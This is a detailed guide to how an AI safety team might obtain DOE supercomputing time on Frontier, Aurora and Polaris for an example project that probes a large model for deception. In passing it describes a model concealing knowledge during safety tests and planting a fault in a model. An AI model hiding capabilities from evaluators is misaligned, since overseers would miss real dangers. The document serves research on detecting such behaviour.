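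A team can also seek a sponsor by applying for a grant. DOE announced its annual Open Call on September 29, 2026 (*Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research*, 2026). The call covers seven programs, including ASCR, and accepts work that falls outside the Office of Science's narrower funding calls, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Opens $400M Office of Science Funding Call for FY 2027*. It therefore suits safety research better than a call with fixed topics. A winning team would have funding and a DOE program manager, the two things ALCC asks for. But it would have to go through two competitions in a row, and a one-year project may not have time for that.

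DOE sometimes funds independent testing in its own right, though its clearest recent example is in quantum computing. In September 2026 it offered $45 million for a testbed at national laboratories to evaluate quantum computers independently, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Opens $215M Quantum Genesis Competition for Fault-Tolerant Systems*. There seems to be no similar call for AI models.

The Office of Science has also asked its advisory committee for recommendations by March 2027 on open AI models for science. The office's *Charges to the Office of Science Advisory Committee* include a request to balance scientific openness with economic and national security. The charges don't mention AI safety, but the committee's advice could give program managers more reason to care about how open models behave.

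#### The Genesis Mission and AIQ

The only DOE team with "safety" in its name that might suit general research on AI models is in the Genesis Mission's Transformational AI Models Consortium, which develops AI models and shared software for DOE science. A diagram in the DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) shows the consortium's teams, including "Model Evaluation" and "Safety and Security". The slides don't explain what either team studies, and "Safety and Security" could mean detecting deception or keeping intruders away from the models. A safety group should still contact both teams, because their members may know which program managers are interested.

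The mission's main funding call is less promising. It offers about $294 million across 21 topics, and the Department of Energy (2026) told applicants in a March webinar that proposals should address challenges from that list. AI safety is not one of the topics. The Office of Science sponsors the two closest ones, "AI for Scientific Reasoning" and "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows".

The call's structure would suit exploratory work fairly well. Small teams receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to test an idea. After about six months, DOE decides whether they may compete for a larger award of $6 million to $15 million over three years. The example project is structured the same way, but ALCC has no equally explicit arrangement for computing time.

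The 2026 deadlines for new teams passed in April and May. The call remains open until December 17, 2026, so that winners of small awards can apply for large ones. DOE plans another competition with updated topics in fiscal year 2027, according to the DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission*.

AIQ oversees the whole mission, but it looks like a poor sponsor for now. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that DOE created the office in late 2025 and keeps it separate from the Office of Science. AIQ received no funding of its own for 2026. The $1.2 billion it wants for 2027 is mainly for supercomputers and related infrastructure. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum* gives it no duty to evaluate AI models or make them safe.

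#### NNSA

NNSA has the clearest responsibility for AI safety, but only for nuclear and radiological risk. It leads the government's safety tests of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) in that area, according to the Department of Energy's *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE*. DOE also coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats.

The White House's 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* told DOE to develop rapid tests of this kind, mainly through NNSA. The work continues, whether or not the memorandum still applies. NNSA has requested 2027 funding to apply a repeatable framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. It has also worked with the AI company Anthropic on a tool that flags possible nuclear misuse, as Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* reports.

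NNSA is also investing in computing for these tests, through a $28.4 million modernization project that covers wildfire monitoring and radiological emergencies too. One part of the project will help NNSA "rapidly build, deploy, and rigorously test AI models for nuclear security", according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*.

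Frontier and Aurora are least able to host the work NNSA most wants, because their rules exclude information about developing nuclear weapons and ALCC projects have to release meaningful results. NNSA would more plausibly sponsor research that develops testing methods on harmless topics. If a model can conceal knowledge during a test, NNSA's assessments may miss a real danger. A probe that detects such concealment on questions about cooking or history might also work on questions about uranium, which NNSA could check on its own computers.

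This argument is reasonable, but there is no sign that NNSA is looking for such projects. It runs its part of the Genesis Mission through a separate mechanism. NNSA asked companies and universities to submit ideas by January 23, 2026, mainly on classified AI, training data, model development and partnerships.

#### Other offices

DOE's cybersecurity and emergency response office plans to expand its work against hostile uses of AI and keep investing in its AI testbed. It sends the money for this work directly to national laboratories, so an outside team would need a partner at one. Its AI budget would fall from $25.5 million in 2026 to $17.8 million in 2027. The office might be interested in research on attacks against AI systems that help run the power grid, but deception in a general-purpose model is far from its usual work.

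Broader federal testing of new AI models is mostly the job of other agencies. In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, announced a multi-agency task force to test leading models for national security risks before release, according to DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. A Commerce grant could meet ALCC's funding requirement, but the team would still have to persuade someone at DOE that the project served DOE's mission.

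## What is discretionary time for, and who decides?

A safety team that can't find a sponsor at DOE, or can't fill in a milestone table for a whole year, can still ask for discretionary time. Researchers can apply in any month, and the computing centers decide, rather than a working group of DOE program managers. But both centers describe this time mainly as a way to prepare for INCITE or ALCC, so a team that wants to use it for the research itself needs to know how strictly they enforce that purpose.

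### Oak Ridge's four project roles

At Oak Ridge, independent referees review each request and advise the Resource Utilization Council, the facility body that makes the decision. The referees record their views on OLCF's *Director’s Discretionary (DD) Allocation Review Form* (2024). They begin by saying whether the project fits one of four roles:

| Role | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership computing preparation | 6 to 12 months | "exploratory pilot projects" and possible future INCITE or ALCC projects |
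| Application software development | up to 12 months | writing, adapting and benchmarking software for simulation, data analysis and workflows |
| Scaling studies | 1 to 6 months | measurements for an INCITE or ALCC proposal that the team is already preparing |
| Strategic partnerships | 6 to 12 months | work in line with the plans of DOE and Oak Ridge |

The first three months of the example project would make a good exploratory pilot. OLCF doesn't define "exploratory pilot", but it lists pilots alongside future INCITE and ALCC projects, which suggests that one doesn't have to lead to a larger bid. Neither INCITE nor ALCC has a similar category for pilots.

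The other roles fit less well. A scaling study would make sense only once the probe had worked and the team was writing a proposal for the large campaign. The software role would cover adapting Nvidia-based tools to Frontier's AMD GPUs, but not nine months of experiments on deception. A strategic partnership can have "science output" as its aim, so it is the least restrictive role for a team that just wants to do research. But the team would need to show that Oak Ridge or DOE already wants the work, which is close to needing a sponsor again.

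Referees then rate the project's scientific merit from 1 to 5, though OLCF tells them to answer only if they are qualified. If the referees are computing experts who don't feel able to assess research on an unusual subject such as deception, the council may have little besides their technical comments to judge the project by.

They also judge whether the size and length of the request are reasonable, and can suggest a different amount. They say whether the team has enough people with the right skills, and rate the application on a scale from "not acceptable" through "good" to "outstanding". Some of their comments go to the applicant without their names, and others go only to the council.

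The form has no question about milestones, so the referees don't have to judge whether each block of time leads to a result by a set date, as INCITE's reviewers do. This is probably the biggest advantage of the discretionary route for a team that can describe its first experiment in detail but its third only vaguely. OLCF may still expect a plan in the application, and a team will find it hard to justify its hours without one.

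### The 20% question comes back

OLCF also has referees classify each proposal as a scientific campaign or software development, and gives them different questions for each type.

For a campaign, the referees look for evidence that the work scales beyond 20% of Frontier and uses the GPUs effectively, and that the team has automated tools to manage its jobs. This can be shown with one large job or many tasks running together, so hundreds of copies of a model would count. For software development, the referees judge the team's strategy by considering whether the compilers and other tools it needs are available on Frontier, whether it will depend on scientific libraries, and whether the team is working on both scalability and GPU performance.

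Reading the campaign question literally would defeat much of the program's purpose, because a team that has never used Frontier can't easily collect such evidence without time on it.

The list of projects suggests that the council doesn't take it literally. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) lists every discretionary project active on Frontier in 2024, with the node-hours it used. More than half used fewer than 1,000 node-hours, which is about half an hour on 20% of the machine. Some had only just started, and some were developing software, which OLCF allows without evidence that the project can fill a fifth of Frontier. Still, it seems unlikely that most of the rest had already shown they could.

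The example team could avoid the problem by first applying as a software project to get its activation-recording program running well on AMD GPUs, and testing the program on the model it wants to study. It would have to do this work anyway, and other researchers could use the result. The team could then request time for the experiments, using its own performance data to support the request. If it applies for a campaign straight away, it should at least explain how it would get from six nodes to 2,000.

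### How Argonne decides

Argonne's written rules are simpler. ALCF's *Director’s Discretionary Allocation Program* describes its awards as "start up" time for researchers preparing for INCITE or ALCC. They usually last three to six months and are renewable. Applicants can come from universities, industry or government agencies and don't need a DOE sponsor. They don't have to file quarterly or final reports, whereas Oak Ridge requires a final report from every discretionary project and quarterly reports from industrial ones.

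At Argonne, an Allocations Committee reviews the requests. Its members come from the center's operations, user support and scientific consulting staff, according to ALCF's *2024 Operational Assessment Report*. They can ask other staff for advice but normally don't use outside referees. The committee considers how ready each team is to use the machine and what the team wants to achieve. Demand is high, and the committee often can't grant the full amount requested.

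A small internal committee may know little about AI safety, and it isn't required to find a reviewer who does. But a safety team has only a few people to persuade, and it can talk to the center's staff before applying. ALCF calls discretionary time "the best place to start" for anyone who has never had an award, so the committee must be used to first-time applicants.

The report sorts discretionary projects into five categories:

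- preparing INCITE or ALCC proposals
- developing or supporting software
- strategic science
- internal work and support for the center
- connecting computers to experimental facilities

The strategic science category covers projects that may be a long way from an INCITE proposal, and projects that offer a problem "worth pursuing". Argonne's examples are industrial research, research under a DOE program for advanced computing, and new uses of the machines, such as linking them to experiments. A safety team could present its project as a new use, but someone at Argonne would have to agree that the problem was strategic.

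Applicants must also show that they need leadership-class resources. Argonne probably applies this requirement more loosely than INCITE applies its similar, toughest question, because the discretionary program also covers smaller machines. One of them, Polaris, has 560 nodes, and 20% of the part that Argonne counts in its statistics is only 99 nodes. Polaris also has Nvidia GPUs, which would spare an AI team much of the work of adapting its software.

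The program also includes Argonne's AI Testbed, which has specialized AI processors from Cerebras, Graphcore, Groq and SambaNova. These might suit a team that only wants to run many prompts through a model. Recording and altering activations would probably require new software for each kind of processor.

### Who used the time in 2024

The two centers' reports are fairly detailed about discretionary use in 2024, but Argonne's covers Polaris and not Aurora. The project counts below are totals from the published lists, and the share for Polaris is calculated from the hours each program used.

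| | Frontier | Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| Projects listed | about 200 | about 360, including training and internal work |
| Computer science projects | about 50 | about 100 |
| Node-hours used | 6.8 million | 966,000 |
| Share of hours used by the three programs | 10% | 23% |

Computer science appears to be the largest field on both machines. The rest of Frontier's list is mostly astrophysics, materials, chemistry, fluid dynamics, biology and climate, but many of these fields include projects to train large AI models for weather, astronomy, materials or medicine. About a dozen projects have codes that seem to stand for machine learning. A safety team's request for time to work on a large AI model would therefore not look unusual, though its research question might. Both lists also include a few projects on whether AI models are secure or trustworthy.

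Discretionary projects got far more than their nominal 10% of the time on Polaris, partly because ALCC projects used less than half of the time set aside for them. Discretionary jobs run at lower priority than INCITE and ALCC jobs, so they can use time when the machine would otherwise be idle, but they may have to wait when it is busy. Argonne doesn't guarantee that a project can use all the time it is allocated.

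Discretionary projects on Polaris also used only about a third of the nearly 2.9 million node-hours that ALCF allocated to them. That total exaggerates what was available at any one moment, since an award that lasts only three months counts in full. ALCF attributes the unused time to "the exploratory nature of the projects", and deliberately allocates more time than it has because it expects some to be left over. This is reassuring for a team that may have to cancel its main experiment.

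On Frontier, the average award was roughly 28,800 node-hours, but a few projects dominated. Four of them used nearly two-thirds of all the discretionary time:

- an Oak Ridge project to train an AI model for weather and climate, with 1.9 million node-hours
- a materials simulation project led from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with just over 1 million
- a chemistry project for drug discovery led from the University of Melbourne, with about 807,000
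- an astrophysics project led from the University of Pittsburgh, with about 571,000

About 45 projects used no time. Some probably started too late in the year, and other teams may have run into delays or lost interest.

These large users also help explain the report's figures on capability computing. Jobs that filled at least 20% of Frontier used 56% of INCITE's hours and 54% of ALCC's, but nearly 58% of the hours for all projects, so discretionary projects must have raised the average. If the 58% figure covers only the three programs, about three-quarters of discretionary hours went to jobs of that size. The director's reserve therefore supports a few very large runs and many small tests, with relatively little in between. The example team would start with a small test.

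DOE gives Oak Ridge a reason to favor very large runs, called capability jobs. It expected these to account for at least 35% of the hours used on Frontier in 2024. But Oak Ridge passed that target easily, so it also had plenty of room for small jobs.

### Preparation, or research for its own sake?

The centers describe the purpose of discretionary time differently in different places. In its guide for new users, OLCF says that discretionary projects are "dedicated to" preparing for leadership computing, scaling up for INCITE and ALCC, and improving software performance. Argonne uses almost the same words. A researcher who read only these pages would conclude that discretionary time is for preparatory work.

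The centers' reports to DOE describe a broader purpose for discretionary time. Abraham and colleagues give the Oak Ridge program three goals: preparation for the competitions, a wider range of users "by enabling new and nontraditional research topics", and research partnerships that serve DOE and Oak Ridge. Research on the safety of AI models is surely nontraditional on a machine built largely for physics and engineering. They also write that partnerships can be in areas that are entirely new to supercomputing or that need nurturing. ALCF reports that its discretionary time went partly to "real science of strategic importance".

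The Melbourne project is the best evidence that a discretionary award can produce important research. The Oak Ridge report's scientific highlights include a simulation of molecules by the project's leader, Giuseppe Barca, that was a thousand times larger and faster than any before it. The project's title matches that work, so his team probably did at least some of it on discretionary time. David Keyes, at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, led a discretionary project on compressing climate model output. The project used about 169,000 node-hours, and the report highlights work on the same subject by a team from his university.

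These examples may not help a safety team much. Both projects could use a very large part of the machine at once and produce record-breaking results, which are valuable to a center that has to justify its cost. Oak Ridge says in its report that it considers the strategic impact of the expected results and how well the team can use leadership resources. A probe that works on some subjects and fails on others might be good science, but it would not score highly on either criterion.

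Still, a center can't easily separate research from preparation. The example team's first experiment is preparation for an INCITE proposal, but it is also the first result of the research, which the team could publish even if it never applied to INCITE.

The team can therefore accurately describe its first three months as preparation. That description would be harder to justify if the probe failed and the team wanted to go back to small models. That work might be the most useful next step, but it doesn't need Frontier or Aurora and would no longer lead toward a large campaign. The team would probably do better to run it on a university cluster and return to Oak Ridge or Argonne when it had a new probe to test on the large model.

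### Can a team keep renewing?

Oak Ridge's discretionary awards normally last a year or less. Teams can request three-month extensions or a renewal of up to 12 more months, so a project could run for about two years. Argonne's awards are shorter but also renewable, and the leader of an active project can ask for more hours before the award ends. Neither center states a maximum number of renewals.

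Some researchers have received several awards. Irina Rish, of the University of Montreal, led three projects on Oak Ridge's 2024 list for Frontier. Two were titled "Large-Scale AI Models". One of these used none of its 20,000 node-hours, and the other used about 11,000 of its 19,000. The third project, on the continual training of foundation models, used 27,000 of its 30,000. She also had time on Summit, Frontier's predecessor. The list doesn't show when each award began, but an AI researcher at a foreign university was evidently able to get several, even though one went unused.

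A project can also use far more time than its latest award suggests. The Melbourne project's most recent allocation was 20,000 node-hours, but the project used about 40 times that much that year. Abraham and colleagues don't explain the difference. The team may have had a larger allocation earlier in the year, or Oak Ridge may have let it keep running. Either way, a team whose early results impress the center might get far more time than a typical first award provides.

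But a team can't count on renewal, because each one is a new decision by people who expect most projects to move on to INCITE or ALCC, or to finish. If the example team asked for a third year without having applied to either program, it would need a good explanation. It could point to published results or to software that others were using. A rejected INCITE proposal might also help, since INCITE's awards committee sometimes steers promising but unready teams toward discretionary time.

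### Other small routes

Some university researchers can also get access to Argonne's machines through its Lighthouse Initiative. According to ALCF's 2024 report, the initiative gives staff at a university's computing center access to the machines, training and a dedicated contact. The staff then help local researchers move from the university's own cluster to Argonne's machines, and later to allocations of their own. Argonne had three partners in 2024, so this helps only teams at a partner university, but it would be an easy way for them to run a first test.

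Occasionally, a center also creates an allocation program for a machine that is about to retire. Oak Ridge kept Summit running through most of 2024 and offered its time through a one-year program called SummitPLUS, which accepted 108 of 169 proposals, a much higher success rate than INCITE's. The average award was 175,000 node-hours. Applicants had about six weeks to apply and needed software that was ready to run. A safety team can't plan around an offer like this, but it could use one if it already had tested code and a short proposal.

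NERSC, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory computing center that runs Perlmutter, has its own small programs for allocating time. It makes exploratory awards, keeps a director's reserve and has issued a call for projects in "AI for Science". The exploratory awards seem closest to what a new team needs. But NERSC mainly serves research supported by DOE's Office of Science, so a safety team would probably have to show relevance to DOE's mission, as it would for ALCC. Judging by its name, the AI call is for research that uses AI to answer scientific questions. A study of deception might fit if it used scientific scenarios that could also interest ASCR.

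The NAIRR Pilot's description fits safety research best, since ALCF says the program is for projects "related to advancing AI research". A safety team wouldn't have to present its work as physics or chemistry, or explain why DOE should care about it. Argonne's 2024 list includes at least one NAIRR project, from the University of Connecticut, which received about 2,600 node-hours on Polaris to build a fast AI model of water on mountain slopes. The project is listed among the discretionary awards, so Argonne seems to take NAIRR time from the same reserve. An award of that size could be enough for a first test of a probe, but the large campaign would need far more.

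## How much time does each route give, and what would it buy?

INCITE expects its 2027 awards to be at least 25 times as large as a typical discretionary award at Oak Ridge, and an ALCC award can fall anywhere in between. A safety team therefore has to estimate its node-hours before choosing a route, which is hard when the size of the second experiment depends on the result of the first.

The table gives allocation sizes in node-hours. The ALCC limits come from the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*, the INCITE range from INCITE's instructions to authors, and the typical discretionary award from OLCF's guide for new users.

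| Route | Machine | One project | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE 2027 | Frontier or Aurora | 500,000 to 2 million expected | up to 60% of each machine |
| ALCC | Frontier | at most 2 million | 20 million |
| ALCC | Aurora | at most 2 million | 16 million |
| ALCC | Polaris | at most 150,000 | 750,000 or 1 million |
| ALCC | Perlmutter, GPU nodes | at most 300,000 | 1.25 million |
| ALCC | Perlmutter, CPU nodes | at most 550,000 | 2.25 million |
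| Discretionary | Frontier | usually 15,000 to 20,000 | about 6 million a year |

INCITE will consider requests above 2 million node-hours, but the team must be "very explicit" about why it needs so much. ALCC's limits are firmer. No project can take more than a tenth of ALCC's hours on Frontier, so at least ten projects can get time there.

DOE's pages give different totals for Polaris. The total is 750,000 node-hours in the list of limits, while the DOE Office of Science estimates 1 million in its call for proposals. The call is probably more current, because the list still refers to pre-proposals, which DOE has dropped. The difference hardly matters to an individual team, which can't request more than 150,000 node-hours either way.

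### INCITE's minimum

INCITE warns that it may consider requests for less than 20% of the average award too small. It doesn't state an average, only the range of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, so the cutoff could be from 100,000 to 400,000 node-hours.

INCITE (2026) describes 75 winning projects from the latest awards and lists the hours each received. The average award, calculated from those descriptions, was about 737,000 node-hours on Frontier and 815,000 on Aurora. A fifth of the average award is roughly 150,000 node-hours on either machine.

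Winners on Frontier usually get much more than the minimum. The smallest award for Frontier alone was 395,700 node-hours, and the smallest for Aurora alone was 150,000. One project got only 64,000 node-hours on Polaris, but INCITE no longer offers that machine.

This doesn't show that INCITE turns down small requests, because INCITE doesn't publish what the losing teams asked for. It has also made smaller awards on Frontier. In the 2024 round, a project on medical language models received 200,000 node-hours, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* (2023).

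INCITE makes two exceptions to the minimum:

- The project develops algorithms or does other computer science work that needs a large fraction of the machine, but not for long. The fraction can be of the computing power, the memory, the network or another resource.
- The team clearly explains why it needs some other feature of the machine or of the center's infrastructure.

The first exception could suit AI safety research, which INCITE would probably class as computer science. Only two of the 75 published descriptions list computer science as the field. One project, on algorithms for quantum computers, received a fairly modest 200,000 node-hours on Aurora and 40,000 on Polaris. The other received 3 million on Aurora, the largest award of the round.

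### The sizes that only ALCC serves

A request for about 20,000 to 150,000 node-hours is too big for a typical discretionary award and probably too small for INCITE. ALCC is the only one of the three programs designed for requests of that size. DOE describes ALCC awards as "small-medium" and says the program supports a range of sizes to broaden access. Oak Ridge has let a few discretionary projects use far more than 20,000 node-hours, but a new team can't count on that.

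A team that needs 150,000 to 500,000 node-hours could apply to INCITE, but that is less than INCITE expects to award, so ALCC is the safer choice on size alone. Either program could fit a request for between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. A team that needs more than 2 million on one machine has to apply to INCITE.

A project in the first of these ranges has no easy route to computing time if its team needs a DOE sponsor and can't find one. The team could split the work into several discretionary requests, enlarge it until INCITE would consider it, or argue for one of INCITE's exceptions. Enlarging the work is risky because INCITE's reviewers check whether each block of hours is necessary.

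### What the example project would need

The example team's trillion-parameter model can run on six Frontier nodes, but eight is a safer number to budget for. Each prompt being processed takes up extra memory, as do the activations that the team's software records. A model is also usually easier to divide among the 64 GPUs in eight nodes than the 48 in six.

A fifth of Frontier could run about 245 copies at once with eight nodes per copy, or 330 with six. The next table shows what a project could do with different amounts of time.

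| Node-hours | Running time for one copy | Copies running all year | Time on a fifth of Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,500 hours | less than one | 10 hours |
| 150,000 | 18,750 hours | 2 | 3 days |
| 500,000 | 62,500 hours | 7 | 11 days |
| 2 million | 250,000 hours | 29 | 6 weeks |

In the first stage of the project, the team would use about 17,500 node-hours if it kept one copy running continuously for three months while it trained and tested the probe. A typical discretionary award would cover that. The team would more likely run several copies for a few hours, study the results for a week and then start again, but the total could be similar.

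The large campaign needs much more computing time. Running 330 copies for three days adds up to nearly 24,000 hours of running time across all copies, which uses about 190,000 node-hours. That is about ten times a typical discretionary award, but well under half of the smallest award INCITE expects to make on Frontier or Aurora.

The campaign fits INCITE's first exception fairly well, because it needs a fifth of the machine for only about four days and is arguably computer science. But the exception may be meant for a different kind of work, such as testing a new algorithm at full scale, so the team should ask the program manager before relying on it. INCITE invites applicants to ask about the size of their request.

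If the probe fails, the team goes back to small models. Training 200 of them, each on four nodes for six hours, would take 4,800 node-hours, which is less than the team spent on the first stage.

The whole project could therefore use anywhere from about 22,000 to 207,000 node-hours, depending on whether the probe works. If the team requests the larger amount and the probe fails, nearly 90% of the allocation will go unused. If it requests the smaller amount and the probe works, it will have to apply again before it can run the campaign. The team could reduce these risks by planning a smaller campaign, with fewer scenarios, and requesting more time only if the results justify it.

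### What these estimates leave out

The biggest omission is speed. Node-hours determine how long a copy of the model can run, but the team cares about how much text it can process in that time. Speed depends on prompt length, how many prompts the model handles at once, how well the software works on AMD's GPUs, and how much recording activations slows the model down. Many of the largest open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster than their size suggests.

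If one copy processed 1,000 tokens a second, a 20,000 node-hour award would cover 9 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, it would cover 900 million. Both speeds are guesses, and the tenfold difference between them affects the budget far more than whether a copy runs on six or eight nodes. A short test on Frontier would measure the actual speed and might take only a few hundred node-hours.

Even a team with a small award could run out of storage before it runs out of computing time. At 840,000 bytes of activations per token, 9 billion tokens would take up about 7.6 petabytes, far above INCITE's one-petabyte threshold.

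The estimates also leave out:

- adapting and testing the software
- jobs that crash and have to run again
- loading 2,000 GB of parameters each time a copy starts
- control experiments, such as testing the probe on a second large model
- extra runs that a journal's reviewers might request

These could add a lot. The estimates also assume that the team only runs the large model, without retraining it. Retraining even a small part of a trillion-parameter model takes considerably more memory than running the model, so planting a fault in the large model would need a separate budget.

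On the other hand, the team could store each parameter in one byte instead of two and fit a copy on about four nodes. The campaign would then take about 95,000 node-hours, assuming each copy ran at the same speed. That is below even the lowest reading of INCITE's minimum and in the range that only ALCC covers. But compression slightly changes a model's activations, so the team would have to check that the probe still worked the same way.

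All of these figures are for Frontier, and the team would have to repeat the calculation before requesting time on Aurora.

### How many applicants win?

INCITE has become more competitive as more researchers have applied. The 2023 figures come from Newswise's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 56 projects*, the 2024 figures from HPCwire, and the 2026 figures from INCITE (2025).

| Round | Proposals | Awards | Share that won | Node-hours requested |
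|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 97 | 56 | 58% | over 102 million |
| 2024 | 108 | 75 | 69% | over 103.5 million |
| 2026 | 143 | 75 | 52% | over 141 million |

The hours are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 round included older machines whose nodes did less work per hour. INCITE doesn't seem to have announced its 2027 awards yet.

The count of 75 for 2026 is probably slightly low. OLCF (2026) gives the same number, and INCITE's later file of project descriptions also has 75 entries, but that file omits a weather project that INCITE had announced as a winner.

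New applicants face worse odds than the table suggests, because it includes renewals. INCITE's descriptions cover 56 new projects and 19 renewals. The 46% success rate for new proposals in that round implies about 122 new proposals and 21 renewal requests, which would mean that about nine in ten renewals succeeded. A safety team with an average proposal would have slightly less than an even chance of winning time at first, and a much better chance of renewing it.

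The early career track doesn't look any easier, even using the 14 awards INCITE announced for 2026 rather than the 13 its staff reported in a later webinar.

Winners seem to get most of the time they ask for. In the 2026 round, teams requested an average of just under 1 million node-hours per proposal, and the average winner received about 925,000 across all machines. This comparison is rough, because winners may have asked for more than losers did, but it suggests that INCITE would rather support a limited number of projects properly than give everyone a little. If so, teams have little reason to inflate their requests in the expectation that INCITE will halve them.

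The odds at ALCC are harder to judge, because DOE's call doesn't give the number of teams that applied or won in earlier rounds. Applicants for 2025–2026 requested five times the available hours, while applicants in INCITE's 2026 round requested about twice what the winners received. By this measure ALCC is much more competitive. This may be partly because it asks for less technical evidence, which lets more teams apply. INCITE applicants must produce scaling data before they apply, which probably discourages many weaker proposals.

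Competition for ALCC time also affects how much a team should request. If the working group has five times as many requests as it can meet, a request for 100,000 node-hours is easier to fit in than one for 2 million. DOE's reviewers consider what a project could achieve with less time, though DOE doesn't say it favors small requests.

Small discretionary awards probably have the best odds. A tenth of Frontier's time would cover about 300 awards a year of 20,000 node-hours each, and only about 200 discretionary projects were active there in 2024. Even with a few very large projects taking most of the hours, Oak Ridge is unlikely to run out of hours for teams that want to run one copy of a model for a few months. Those teams still have to persuade the center that their work belongs on Frontier.

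## How long does it take, and what happens when the plan changes?

INCITE and ALCC each accept proposals once a year, and winners can't start until months after the deadline. A safety team that needs one result before it can plan the next experiment has to fit its research around those dates. The team can request discretionary time year-round, but must still finish paperwork before anyone can log in.

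### The two annual calendars

In their latest rounds, INCITE and the DOE Office of Science each gave applicants about ten weeks to submit a proposal.

| | INCITE, 2027 round | ALCC, 2026–2027 round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications opened | April 8, 2026 | November 17, 2025 |
| Applications closed | June 15, 2026 | January 26, 2026 |
| Applicants hear the result | around the end of October | late May |
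| Computing time starts | January 2027 | July 1, 2026 |
| Wait after the deadline | about 6½ months | about 5 months |
| Wait for a team that just missed the deadline | about 18½ months | about 17 months |

The last row assumes that the dates stay the same each year, but they can change. INCITE said in its December 2024 policies that its call closes toward the end of June. A team relying on that would have missed the 2027 deadline by about two weeks.

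A team that could use either program would have a shorter maximum wait. If it had an idea just after ALCC's January deadline, it could apply to INCITE in June and start the following January, 11 months after the idea. If it had the idea just after INCITE's June deadline, it could apply to ALCC and start about 12½ months after the idea. But this only works if the project falls within DOE's research priority areas, as ALCC requires, and is the right size for both programs.

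INCITE applicants also have to measure how their software performs before they apply, and INCITE advises them to request discretionary time for this at least two months before the call closes. For the 2027 round, that meant by mid-April, more than eight months before the winners could begin.

Argonne set a faster schedule for APEX, a program for new uses of AI in science that invited proposals in early 2026. Applications closed on February 27, and Argonne planned to notify winners on March 27 and start projects on May 1, about two months after the deadline, according to insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026). APEX is for researchers who apply AI to a scientific field, so a study of deception would be an awkward fit.

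### Were the 2026 INCITE awards late?

OLCF's announcement of the 2026 INCITE winners is dated April 7, 2026, more than three months after their computing time was supposed to start. If INCITE had decided that late, applicants would have to plan for a much longer wait than the calendar suggests.

INCITE probably decided on time. Its copy of the announcement is dated November 17, 2025, although INCITE seems to have uploaded it only in May 2026. The text describes a four-month review, which would run from a June deadline to October. INCITE had planned the announcement for November, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access*, and had announced its 2024 awards on November 14, 2023.

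None of this shows when the winners learned of their awards, since someone could have written the text in November and held it back. INCITE notifies applicants directly, so a late press release didn't necessarily delay anyone's research.

### From approval to the first job

A team that wins time can't start right away. At Oak Ridge, the principal investigator must first go through a personnel check, which OLCF warns may take 15 days or more. The export-control review and the user agreement must also be complete before Oak Ridge creates the project and lets team members apply for accounts. Foreign nationals on the team go through their own personnel check, which takes another 15 to 35 days after they send in their information.

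These checks happen one after the other, so a team with foreign members can expect to wait at least 30 to 50 days after approval, even if every institution has already signed. The principal investigator also needs a user account, so a foreign investigator may have to wait for both checks.

INCITE winners have about two months between the decision and the start of the year, which should be enough time to get everyone access, but ALCC winners have only about one month. If the example team learned of its award on May 29 and needed 50 days, its last members would get access around July 18, two and a half weeks into the allocation.

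Legal review of the user agreement can cause a longer delay. INCITE warns that an institution that can't sign promptly may put the award at risk. Both centers publish their agreements online, so a small nonprofit can have a lawyer read them while it waits for the decision. Including someone who already has an Oak Ridge account would also help, because existing users can join a new project with the same login.

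### How quickly can a team get discretionary time?

Neither center seems to publish how long it takes to decide on a discretionary request. The best clue is INCITE's advice to apply for discretionary time two months before the INCITE deadline. Those two months have to cover the decision, the paperwork and the performance tests, so INCITE must expect a decision within weeks.

In 2013, the Resource Utilization Council, which decides on discretionary projects at Oak Ridge, reviewed special requests every week, according to an archived OLCF page, *Special Requests and Policy Exemptions*. These requests came from existing users who wanted things like more disk space. New projects also need comments from referees, and collecting those probably takes longer than the council's decision.

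At a guess, a new team with foreign members needs two to three months from request to first job, and a team that already has accounts and signed agreements might need about one month. That is faster than INCITE or ALCC, but too slow for a researcher who wants to follow up on a result next week.

The bigger delay comes after the pilot. Suppose the example team spends three months testing its probe on discretionary time, finds that it works, and applies for time to run a large campaign. If the team finishes the pilot just before ALCC's deadline and has a proposal nearly written, it can start the campaign five months later, in the ninth month of its one-year project. If it finishes just after INCITE's deadline, it has to wait more than a year, and its funding will have run out by then.

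### New models appear during the wait

A safety team also has to choose a model to study, and developers may release a better one before the computing time starts. The effect depends on how often that happens. To illustrate the problem, we assume that a new leading open-weight model comes out every six months.

At that pace, a model that was new when INCITE applications closed in June 2026 would have one successor by January 2027 and three by the end of 2027. A model that was new at ALCC's deadline would still be current when the award began in July 2026, and would have two successors by the following June. If developers released a new model every three months, the INCITE team's model would be six generations old by the time the team finished its work.

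An old model can still be worth studying. If a probe detects lies in one large model, researchers learn something about how to build probes and can repeat the test on a newer model. But the model's age weakens the case for using a leadership machine if the team argued that it needed to study the most capable open model available.

The team could reduce the problem by proposing to use the best open-weight model that fits on a set number of Frontier nodes, such as eight, and naming a current model as an example. It could then switch models without changing the number of nodes per copy, though it would still need to measure the new model's speed.

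### Renewing an INCITE award

INCITE makes awards for one to three years, but it considers multiyear requests only if they are exceptional. It may instead offer a single year and ask for a new proposal with more detail about the later work. Exploratory teams are likely to get this response because they can give less detail about their second year.

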